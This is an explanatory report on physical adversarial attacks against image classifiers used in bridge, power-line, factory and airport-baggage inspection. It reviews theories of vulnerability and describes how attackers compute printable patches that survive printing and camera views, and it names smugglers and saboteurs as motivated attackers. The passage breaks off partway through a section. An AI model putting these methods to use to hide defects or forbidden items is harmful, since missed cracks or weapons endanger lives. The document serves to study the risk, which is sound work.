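# Physical objects that fool image classifiers, and the limits they set on learned inspection

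## How image classifiers are used in inspection, and what it means to fool one

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "crack" or "no crack". Today it is almost always a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It uses thousands of pictures labelled by people to learn how to tell the categories apart, instead of following rules written by programmers. Bridge owners, electricity companies, manufacturers and airports use classifiers to search for defects and forbidden items, mainly because a classifier processes images much faster than an inspector does.

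Researchers have known since 2013 that someone can alter a picture so that a neural network misclassifies it while a person still recognises it easily. Since 2016 they have known that the alteration can be on a physical object in front of the camera. This matters most where a model helps decide which bridge gets a repair crew or which bag an officer opens, because people can die if a crack or weapon is missed.

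### What the models put out

A classifier gives a whole picture a score for each category. An object detector also gives the position of each object it finds, by returning a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a category and a score. The drone in *Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV* (2026) uses a detector to put boxes around the insulators on a transmission tower. It combines the boxes with laser range measurements to locate each insulator, then flies to good positions for the inspection photographs.

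A segmentation model labels every pixel, which yields the shape and size that maintenance engineers often need. *Inspect Any Crack* (2026) describes software that converts crack pixels into a width, an affected area and a severity score. When the images met the recommended resolution, its widths differed from digital caliper measurements by an average of 7.33% at 41 spots.

To turn these outputs into alarms, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a defect. Suppose a model gives a metal casting a crack score of 0.62. The casting goes to an inspector if the threshold is 0.5, but to the customer if it is 0.7. A lower threshold catches more cracks but also sends more sound castings back for checking. An attacker can get the cracked casting past a threshold of 0.5 by lowering its score from 0.62 to 0.49, without bringing it close to zero.

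### From the object to the repair

In a learned inspection system, a camera or scanner captures an image of an object using light or X-rays. A model scores the image, and a threshold on the score determines whether to raise an alarm. A person reviews the alarms, and somebody then decides whether to repair, reject or search the object. The details differ a good deal between trades, and they determine what happens after a miss.

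*Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that flies a planned route about 5 metres from the bridge, taking photographs in which each pixel covers 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. A computer on the ground cuts the photographs into small tiles, and a classifier marks each tile as crack or non-crack. Inspectors review the tiles marked as cracks. The workflow discards the other tiles or gives them low priority, so inspectors are unlikely to catch a crack that the classifier missed.

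Misses are common even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. On a public set of bridge-deck photographs it reached 93% accuracy, but 85% of the pictures show no crack, so a program that always answered "no crack" would score 85%. The classifier found only 68% of the 304 cracked tiles. The published rates work out to about 97 misses and 41 false alarms. Another version of the model missed about 77 tiles and raised about 85 false alarms, but Li and colleagues chose a version with fewer false alarms to save inspectors checking work. One crack usually crosses several tiles, and the drone's photographs overlap, so missing a third of the cracked tiles does not mean missing a third of the cracks.

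US electricity companies already send camera drones along their lines, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Drones for Maintenance Inspections* (2026). *Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure* (Masabathula, Vanapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper system, in which staff of an Indian distribution company photograph poles with ordinary phones. Simple rules reject blurred or dark pictures, a detector finds the pole, and a classifier rejects pictures taken from a skewed angle. Another model then marks the top and bottom of the pole, and the system calculates the lean from those two points. A pole counts as leaning if it is tilted more than 10 degrees in the picture, which can differ from its actual tilt. A segmentation model separates branches from wires to check whether trees have grown too close.

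The company tried the system on five feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to its customers. The system identified 1,222 defects, and the records show that 84 of them were repaired during the study. Finding a defect can prevent a power cut only if someone then repairs it, and Masabathula and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that the system reduced power cuts.

A factory line is simpler. For example, a fixed camera under constant light photographs every casting, a model scores each one for defects, and a mechanical arm pushes aside any that score above a threshold. A worker may check the rejects, but a casting that passes may not be inspected again before it is installed in a machine.

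Airport baggage screening has also been moving toward automated detection. In April 2024, scanners used by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) drew a red box around suspected explosives but left guns and knives for officers to spot, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). The agency's head, David Pekoske, expected that with AI "officers won't view quite so many images". *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper the United States presented at a meeting of the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes a deep-learning algorithm that detects prohibited items in carry-on bags so that officers can concentrate on the bags that raise an alarm, with human oversight kept for complex or ambiguous cases.

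Commercial versions are in service. HSToday's *SeeTrue’s AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification* reports that one company's product is running in lanes at several US airports, and Airport Improvement's *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (2026) announces another that picks out the images "requiring operator attention". A miss at such a checkpoint matters much more if no officer looks at the bags that raised no alarm.

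### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, but a person would still judge it correctly. Covering a crack with filler and paint is concealment rather than an adversarial example, because it also deceives a person.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, separate digital from physical attacks by what happens before and after the camera forms its image. A digital attack alters the image file after capture, which requires access to the file. A physical attack alters the object or the scene, so the change has to survive being photographed or scanned. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, put the difference into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

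x′ = x + R(M(δ), c)

Here x is the ordinary picture and δ is the change the attacker has designed. M stands for physically making that change, for instance on a printer, and R for the camera's capture of the result under conditions c, such as light, angle and distance. A digital attack skips both steps and uses x + δ directly. Making and capturing the change both lose detail, so most physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a clearly visible printed pattern that covers part of the object or scene, instead of an invisible change. In inspection, the conditions c hardly vary on a factory line but change with the weather and time of day on a bridge.

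The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the medium. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack the attacker does not, but may be able to submit pictures and see the model's answers. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), treats white-box attacks as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the more practical threat. A black-box attacker can also build the attack on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target, meaning that it works there too. A smuggler is unlikely to have a copy of the airport's software, so the threat to baggage screening depends heavily on how well attacks transfer.

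### Reading a table of results

The figures below are invented. They describe a detector that looks for cracks in 1,000 castings, 200 of which have one crack each. The testers run it three times at the same threshold, first on the castings as they are, then with a random printed pattern stuck on the cracked ones, and finally with an attacker's designed pattern of the same size in its place.

| Condition of the cracked castings | Cracks missed (of 200) | Miss rate | Attack success rate | mAP |
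|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20 | 10% | – | 88 |
| Random pattern | 26 | 13% | – | 85 |
| Designed pattern | 120 | 60% | 60% | 47 |

A false negative, or miss, is a real defect or forbidden item that the system fails to report. The detector misses 20 before anyone interferes. The random pattern in the middle row adds six, which is the effect of covering part of the surface with something unfamiliar. Comparing the last row with the middle row shows how many of the extra misses come from the pattern's design.

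The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. The detector missed 20 of these cracks even without the pattern. If it still misses those 20, the pattern hid 100 of the 180 cracks the detector would otherwise have found, or 56%. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but percentages from studies that count differently can't be compared directly.

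Mean average precision (mAP) is a standard score for detectors, from 0 to 100, that combines misses and false alarms. To compute it, testers decide how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct. They then lower the confidence threshold step by step, recording precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real defects found) at each step. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one category, and mAP is the mean over all categories.

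This makes mAP convenient for ranking detectors but awkward for judging safety. It covers every threshold, whereas an inspection system runs at one, so two detectors with an mAP of 88 can miss quite different numbers of cracks in use. Averaging across categories can also hide a failure in one of them. If a baggage detector handles ten categories and its average precision for knives falls from 90 to 0, its mAP drops by only 9 points.

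### From altered files to photographed prints

Attempts to fool learned filters predate modern image classifiers, with NIST tracing adversarial examples for simple spam filters back to 2004. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image file that would alter a network's classification. They found a hard-to-see change for every network and every picture they tried. Random noise was much less effective. A network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none of the adversarial digits right.

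Szegedy and colleagues also found the first signs of transfer. When they tested digits altered to fool one network on other networks, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, so transfer was strong between some pairs of networks and weak between others.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then offered an explanation for the weakness and an attack that needs much less computation, altering the whole picture in one computed step. One of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This is a problem for any plan to catch attacks by sending low-confidence pictures to a human.

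All of this was done with image files. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether the effect would survive printing and photographing. They altered ordinary photographs to fool Inception v3, a well-known classifier whose internals they had full access to. They printed the originals and the altered versions on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor light, cropped the pictures, and ran them through the classifier.

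At its strongest setting, the one-step method changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier got 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images right, compared with 79.8% of the photographed originals. It had scored 36.3% on the same adversarial images as files, so printing barely weakened the attack. A subtler method that works in many small steps reduced accuracy to 1% on files, but only to 60% on photographed prints. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images.

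Kurakin and colleagues ran a second version, closer to what a real attacker would do, using only pictures whose altered files already fooled the classifier with high confidence. With the one-step method, accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1%. They also showed several prints to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app's answers changed from right to wrong. This demonstrated black-box transfer, but they did not measure a success rate.

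The conditions favored the attacker because the camera pointed nearly straight at the page. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concluded that the prints seem to work only in such limited settings. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) later repeated the experiment with six images. It found that printing destroyed changes computed without accounting for it, while changes that did account for it often reduced accuracy to zero. These experiments also differ from inspection, where the camera sees the object itself rather than a printed picture of it. Kurakin and colleagues altered every pixel in a picture of a washing machine, but nobody had yet altered an actual washing machine.

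### Three separate questions

Whether a classifier can be fooled in an artificial setting and whether learned inspection is unsafe in practice are separate questions that need different evidence. A result like this one therefore does not by itself show that learned inspection is unsafe, or that the problem is only academic.

One question is whether someone can make an object that fools a particular model. Laboratory experiments can test this fairly directly, and they have shown that printed images, when photographed, can fool Inception v3.

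It is harder to tell whether the object would fool the whole system in use. On the bridge, it would have to work in several overlapping photographs, from a distance and in light that the attacker does not choose. A reviewer might also find a visible patch odd. But if the system discards every tile that raises no alarm, no reviewer sees the patch, and fooling the model is nearly enough to fool the system.

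People have plausible reasons to make such an object to fool an inspection. Smugglers want bags to pass, and a saboteur may want damage to go unnoticed until something fails. A contractor may want to hide poor workmanship, and an owner may want to avoid the cost of a repair. Contractors and owners have long, undisturbed access to what is being inspected, and sometimes they also supply the photographs. In that case, sending a picture of a different wall is easier than any attack on a model.

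The real cases that NIST collects come from fraud, and they suggest that attackers use crude methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many of them aimed at unemployment benefits, by people who wore masks or held up pictures and videos of others. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything. People clearly try to get past automated checks when money is at stake, but they use the simplest trick that works, and for a crack in concrete that is probably filler and paint. A computed pattern is worth the trouble only where plain concealment would fail and nobody who might find the pattern strange is looking.

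## Theories of why trained classifiers can be fooled

Researchers have argued about the cause of adversarial examples since Szegedy and colleagues found them in 2013. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism". The cause matters for inspection because it affects whether better training could remove the weakness and whether findings about photographs of cats and trucks apply to images of cracks and welds.

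### Many small changes add up

An early guess was that neural networks are easy to fool because they are too irregular, with pockets of error scattered among the correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks behave too much like a simple weighted sum.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative one by 0.01. Each change moves the score by only 0.0001, but they all push the same way:

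150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so a person would hardly notice it. A shift of 15 in the score is large. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives an example in which an attack raises the probability of a category from 12% to 82%. That takes a shift of only 3.5 on the usual S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities.

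Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01. About half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. What is left over typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

The attacker's change is 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size. In a million random trials, the largest shift in the score would probably be about 0.2. For noise to move the score by 15, each input would have to change by almost 4, but inputs only range from 0 to 1.

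Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. A crack detector that works well on grainy pictures can handle changes that mostly cancel out, but an attacker picks changes that don't. Training on noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with two kinds of random noise added, and the networks still misread 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

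If the linear explanation is right, simple linear classifiers should also be vulnerable, and different models should make the same mistakes. Tests on images of digits confirmed both predictions. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the altered digits. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. This would explain transfer, since models that learn similar weights are most sensitive to changes in the same direction. It also suggests that using several models at once is a weak safeguard, and a group of twelve networks did misclassify 91.1% of the digits designed to fool the whole group.

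Real networks are not exactly linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a picture and its adversarial version lie in a region where the network is exactly linear, and found that they do not. The network was also less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Attacks that take many small steps work better than a single large step, as they did on Kurakin and colleagues' image files, but the extra steps would gain nothing in a truly linear model. So the strict version of the theory is wrong. A looser version still holds, because a network only needs to be roughly linear for thousands of coordinated changes to add up.

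### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

The arithmetic does not explain why a trained network responds so strongly to patterns that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it does so because these patterns actually help predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture. Features that are useful but not robust raise accuracy on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can exploit them to fool the network. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the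 network from using them.

In their main experiment, they slightly altered a photograph of, say, a dog so that a trained network called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat, so the features a person would recognise were consistently paired with the wrong label.

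In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (2019) | CIFAR-10 (2026 repeat) | Restricted ImageNet (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
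| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

A network trained only on "mislabelled" pictures could still sort ordinary ones far better than chance, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and dogs. This is strong evidence that networks use such patterns. It also offers another reason for transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar pictures will learn similar patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

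Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example, pointing to some that Preetum Nakkiran had built without such patterns. Crawford and colleagues measured how common these exceptions are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an alteration that fooled the original also shifted the copies' answers. They called an alteration a bug, meaning a blind spot of that one network, if it hardly shifted the copies' answers. By their loosest cut-off, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs when the attacker could change each pixel value by only one brightness step, compared with 0.2% at eight steps.

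Bugs, the pictures built not to transfer, were also fragile. After a random combination of flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, the classifier labelled 85.7% of them correctly again, but it still mislabelled ordinary adversarial examples 95.1% of the time. Moving a camera changes a picture in similar ways, so a physical attack probably has to rely on patterns that many networks share, which would also make it more likely to transfer.

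One possible cause lies in how networks represent features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then can't all be at right angles to each other, so changing one disturbs others, and an attacker can add up the disturbances. The researchers tested small artificial networks in which they could control superposition exactly. When a network had enough dimensions for every feature, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With superposition, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the training data didn't constrain how the features were arranged, and 98% of the time when the data forced them into the same arrangement.

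Stevinson and colleagues have weaker evidence from image classifiers. When they reduced the last stage of a CIFAR-10 network to two dimensions, the crowding there predicted the side effects of attacks on other categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for the ten categories, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. Gorton and Lewis suspect it may be the primary cause. They found that adversarial training reduces superposition in small networks and affects it in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, but this doesn't rule out other causes.

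### Arguments from geometry

Some theorists have argued that no classifier can escape adversarial examples, whatever it learns. They treat each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per input. In spaces with very many dimensions, if a region fills half the space, almost every point outside it is very close to its edge, a property called concentration of measure. Nearly every correctly classified picture would then be a tiny change away from being misclassified.

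Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) examine a proof of this kind by Ali Shafahi and colleagues in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Suppose the pictures in a category are spread through the space with a density of at most U, and the classifier assigns less than half the space to that category. Then the share of those pictures that the classifier already gets wrong, or that lie within a distance ε of a wrong answer, is at least

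1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the pictures are spread evenly, U is 1. With 150,528 inputs, a typical change of 0.0032 per input, less than one brightness step, corresponds to a distance of about 1.24. By the formula, at least 99.9% of pictures are then vulnerable.

But real pictures are not spread evenly through the space. Almost every point in it looks like static, and photographs of pizza occupy a tiny part of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the space real categories occupy shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows. That makes U so large that the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative. They also cite a proof that a robust classifier can exist if the categories occupy small regions that are far enough apart. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar result for points on a sphere as "a warning about geometry, not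 a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested whether more inputs make attacks easier in practice. They shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels across, trained 192 networks, and measured how small a change would fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most resistant network at each size, the mean squared change needed was about 6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for photographs of food, and over 20 times smaller for identifying which AI program had made a picture. The typical change per pixel was therefore between 2 and 5 times smaller. The trend is real, but the proof doesn't explain it, and whether it comes from the geometry or from the way networks are built is still unknown.

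Another approach measures the set of pictures a network assigns to a category, rather than the set that really belongs there. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random static to find pictures that a network assigned to one category with high confidence, then measured how many dimensions those pictures varied in. For a standard ImageNet network, they varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of one category vary in about 20. Most of the pictures that the network classifies as a dog with high confidence look like noise to a person, and they fill a region so large that it passes close to almost every other picture.

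This predicts that harder-to-fool networks have smaller categories. In 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they did, though even the most robust networks' categories had about 250 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for the real photographs. This correlation doesn't show that smaller categories make networks robust, because adversarial training could cause both.

The feature theory and the geometric theories are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest. A network that responds to thousands of fragile patterns will classify a vast range of pictures as dogs, and its score will change greatly when an attacker alters all those patterns at once.

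### Does resistance cost accuracy?

If fragile patterns help a network to classify ordinary pictures, a network trained to ignore them should do worse on those pictures. Experiments often show this proposed trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to eight brightness steps, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. An inspection system with this loss of accuracy would produce extra misses or false alarms in daily use, even if no one ever attacked it.

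There are good reasons to doubt that robustness always requires a loss of ordinary accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues, whose theory predicts such a loss, describe an artificial problem in which some classifiers are perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training finds one that is both accurate and robust. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered their larger network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. Digits are easy to classify, though, and adversarial training does reduce ordinary accuracy on harder images.

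The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may come partly from a lack of data. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simplified problem, learning to resist attacks takes many more examples than learning to classify, and that the gap grows as the square root of the number of input values. Consistent with this explanation, adding artificially generated images to the training set has made networks more robust in practice. The trade-off therefore seems real for current training on limited data, but it hasn't been shown to hold for every classifier.

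### From pixels to objects

Most of this theory concerns small changes across the whole picture, but a patch makes a large change to a small part of it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists roughly 65 physical attacks, most of which use patches, stickers or clothing.

In the linear example, a patch covering 5% of the picture can change 7,526 inputs. If it changes each by 0.5 in the worst direction, the score moves by about 38, more than twice as far as the invisible change to the whole picture moved it. A random pattern of the same size and strength would typically move it by about 0.4. The example overstates the danger, because a real network is far from linear over such large changes, and a printer and camera blur neighbouring pixels together, so the attacker can't set each one separately.

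The geometric proofs help even less with patches. By their measure of distance, this patch is about 43 units from the original picture, far more than the 1.24 required in the proof above. But that proof assumes the attacker can alter any input, so it doesn't show whether a wrong answer is possible when 95% of the inputs must stay unchanged. Proofs for particular defences can cover patches, but they apply to the defended system and don't explain why ordinary networks fail.

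To fool a classifier, changes to a physical object must also survive printing and being captured by a camera. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) note in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* that subtle changes are the most likely to be lost in printing, and none of the theories predicts which ones will survive. Attackers therefore optimise a pattern over many simulated views, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works.

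### Faint cracks and small datasets

None of the experiments above used cracks or welds, so any conclusion about them is an inference. The linear arithmetic should carry over best, because it depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on what the picture shows. The vulnerability may even be worse for faint targets. In the example, a hairline crack one pixel wide running straight across the picture touches 672 inputs. If it darkens each by 0.2, it adds at most 1.3 to the score, while the attacker's invisible change adds 15. A trained network would give more weight to thin dark lines than this crude model does, but the evidence for a small defect is still weak compared with the total effect of an attacker's small changes across the rest of the picture.

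The resolution results support the same conclusion. Inspectors need high-resolution pictures to see fine cracks, but higher resolution made attacks easier in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' tests. The effect was strongest in tracing AI-generated pictures to their source, and they suggest that this is because the task relies on weaker cues. That explanation is a guess from three datasets, but nothing else in the theoretical work comes closer to evidence about faint defects.

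Fragile features probably matter too, in a different form. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are entangled with meaningful ones from those that are only artefacts of the dataset. Small datasets are likely to have more artefacts. If most of the images of cracked welds in a training set came from one X-ray machine, the grain of that machine's images would predict cracks. An attacker who can only alter the weld may be unable to imitate or remove that grain, so this kind of weakness could do more harm when the company buys a new machine than in an attack.

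Small private datasets might also make transfer harder, since the theories agree that attacks transfer when networks learn similar things. But relying on this would be unwise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues built all their classifiers on networks already trained on large, general image collections. If inspection companies do the same, their classifiers may use the same patterns as everyone else's, including the attacker's. Superposition, at least as Stevinson and colleagues tested it in image classifiers, seems less relevant to a model that only chooses between "crack" and "no crack", because its last stage has no other categories to crowd together.

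The trade-off is likely to be harsher in inspection than on everyday photographs. If robust training needs more examples, a small dataset makes it harder. Nearly all of this work also assumes that a small change never alters the true answer, which is false for faint defects. Changing each pixel by up to eight brightness steps does not turn a truck into a horse, but it can completely erase a crack that is only eight steps darker than the concrete around it. Neither a classifier nor a person could then find the crack in that picture. More training would not help, so the owner would need a closer camera, better light or a different kind of sensor.

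## How a misleading object is computed and made

Someone who alters an object doesn't directly control the pixels the classifier receives. Most of the work in a physical attack therefore goes into predicting how the printer, light, distance and camera will change a pattern, and finding a pattern that still fools the classifier after those changes.

### What printing and photographing destroy

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how often a successful attack failed once the image was printed and photographed, so that the classifier labelled it correctly again. For the one-step method, the failure rate was 12.5% when each pixel value could change by up to 16 brightness levels, and 61.1% when it could change by only two. For a many-step method that aimed for the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability, the rate was 72.2% even at 16 levels. It rose to 87.5% when the researchers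 used only images whose files had fooled the classifier with high confidence. They suspect that the method gets its high confidence from fine adjustments between pixels, which a photograph doesn't preserve.

To see which part of the process undoes the attacks, the researchers applied one simulated change at a time to 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks by two of the methods, and fewer than 20% by the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks by the many-step methods.

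Blur greatly weakens the attack in the linear example, where an invisible change moved the score by 15. Suppose the signs of the weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, and a slightly blurred camera replaces every block of four neighbouring pixels with its average. Many of the attacker's changes then cancel within a block, and the shift shrinks to about 3.8. An attacker who expects the blur can move all four pixels of a block in whichever direction helps most overall, which raises the shift to about 5.6. Getting back to 15 would take a change nearly three times as large, which people would notice more easily.

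Distance has a similar effect, because it determines how much of the surface each pixel covers. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated a drone camera in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of the scene. A two-metre decal designed as a 256-by-256 grid is about 36 pixels across at that scale, and the sensor averages away anything finer. The bridge drone described earlier is much closer to its target, and each of its pixels covers 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. A ten-centimetre patch would therefore be 500 to 1,000 pixels across and would keep far more of its detail.

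Printers make colours less vivid as well as losing detail. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the colours came out on average 46% less vivid than specified. The camera then alters the pattern further. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) points out that earlier physical attacks had assumed that the lens, the sensor and the camera's image processing would leave the pattern intact. Its attacks exploited slight differences in this processing to target individual types of camera, so a result with one camera may not hold for another.

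### One pattern for many views

The standard way to deal with these losses is called expectation over transformation, and it comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary digital attack looks for an altered picture x′ that makes log P(y* | x′) as large as possible, where P(y* | x′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. On a physical object, x′ is the appearance of the surface, and the classifier never receives it directly. It receives t(x′), where t stands for everything that one particular view does to that appearance: the angle, distance, light, printing error and camera noise. The attacker doesn't know which view the camera will get, so they average over many possible ones and choose the x′ that maximises

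E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

- T is the attacker's guess at the range of views and how likely each one is.
- E is the average over views drawn from T.
- x is the original appearance of the object.
- d measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view. Athalye and colleagues used a colour scale on which equal distances look roughly equally different to people.
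- λ sets how heavily visible change counts against the attacker.

One example has two equally likely views, two possible answers and no penalty for visible change. Before any alteration, the true answer scores 1.5 points higher than the target in both views. Texture A lowers this lead by 4 points in the first view but raises it by 1 in the second, while texture B lowers it by 2 in both. With two answers, a lead of m points gives the target a probability of 1/(1 + eᵐ), so the classifier is fooled when the lead is negative.

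| | Lead of true answer, view 1 | Lead of true answer, view 2 | Average lead | Average log-probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.70 |
| Texture A | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Texture B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.47 |

An attacker who tested only the first view would pick A, which does much better than B in that view but fails in the other. B fools the classifier in both views and has the better average, so the formula selects it. The logarithm helps because raising a target probability that is already close to 1 adds almost nothing to the average, whereas a probability near zero in any view lowers it a lot.

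T usually contains infinitely many views, so the attacker can't calculate the average exactly. Instead, the attacker's program draws a few views at random, works out how small changes to the texture would affect the result in each, adjusts the texture slightly, and repeats with new views. In simulation, Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 flat images, which the classifier labeled as the target class in 96.4% of random views on average. For 200 textures on 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, and a few textures had much lower rates. They also used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle from most angles.

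Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a bigger change to the object. The average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for the 3D textures as for the flat images. If the range is too wide, no pattern works. By this reasoning, a fixed factory camera is the easiest target because the attacker has only one view to plan for. The method also guarantees nothing for views outside T, and tests often don't settle whether the object works there. According to *AdvScene* (2026), most studies report results for a few separate viewpoints or distances instead of following the effect continuously through a realistic scene.

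Even within T, a pattern with a good average can fail in some views. Suppose pattern C beats the true answer by 5 points in nine views out of ten and loses by 1 point in the tenth, while pattern D wins by 1 point in all ten. C has the better average log-probability, −0.14 compared with −0.31, so the formula ranks it above D even though it fails in one view. To address this, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, a study of painted patterns that hide cars from detectors, record the combinations of angle, distance and light in which the detector has been hardest to fool and train the pattern on those more often. They prove that this is equivalent to optimising a smoothed version of the worst view instead of the average.

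Several earlier methods failed at similar angles, which Lou and colleagues attribute to the shape of the car and the parts of it that the pattern doesn't cover. If this is also true of other objects, an inspector would do better with a few photographs taken at very different angles than with many taken at nearly the same one, provided a single alarm is enough to get the object checked.

### Keeping the pattern printable

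A pattern that scores well in simulation may be impossible to make, so attackers add a penalty for unprintable designs to the formula they optimise. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this for stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign. They also used real photographs of the sign alongside simulated changes, because simulation alone may miss physical effects.

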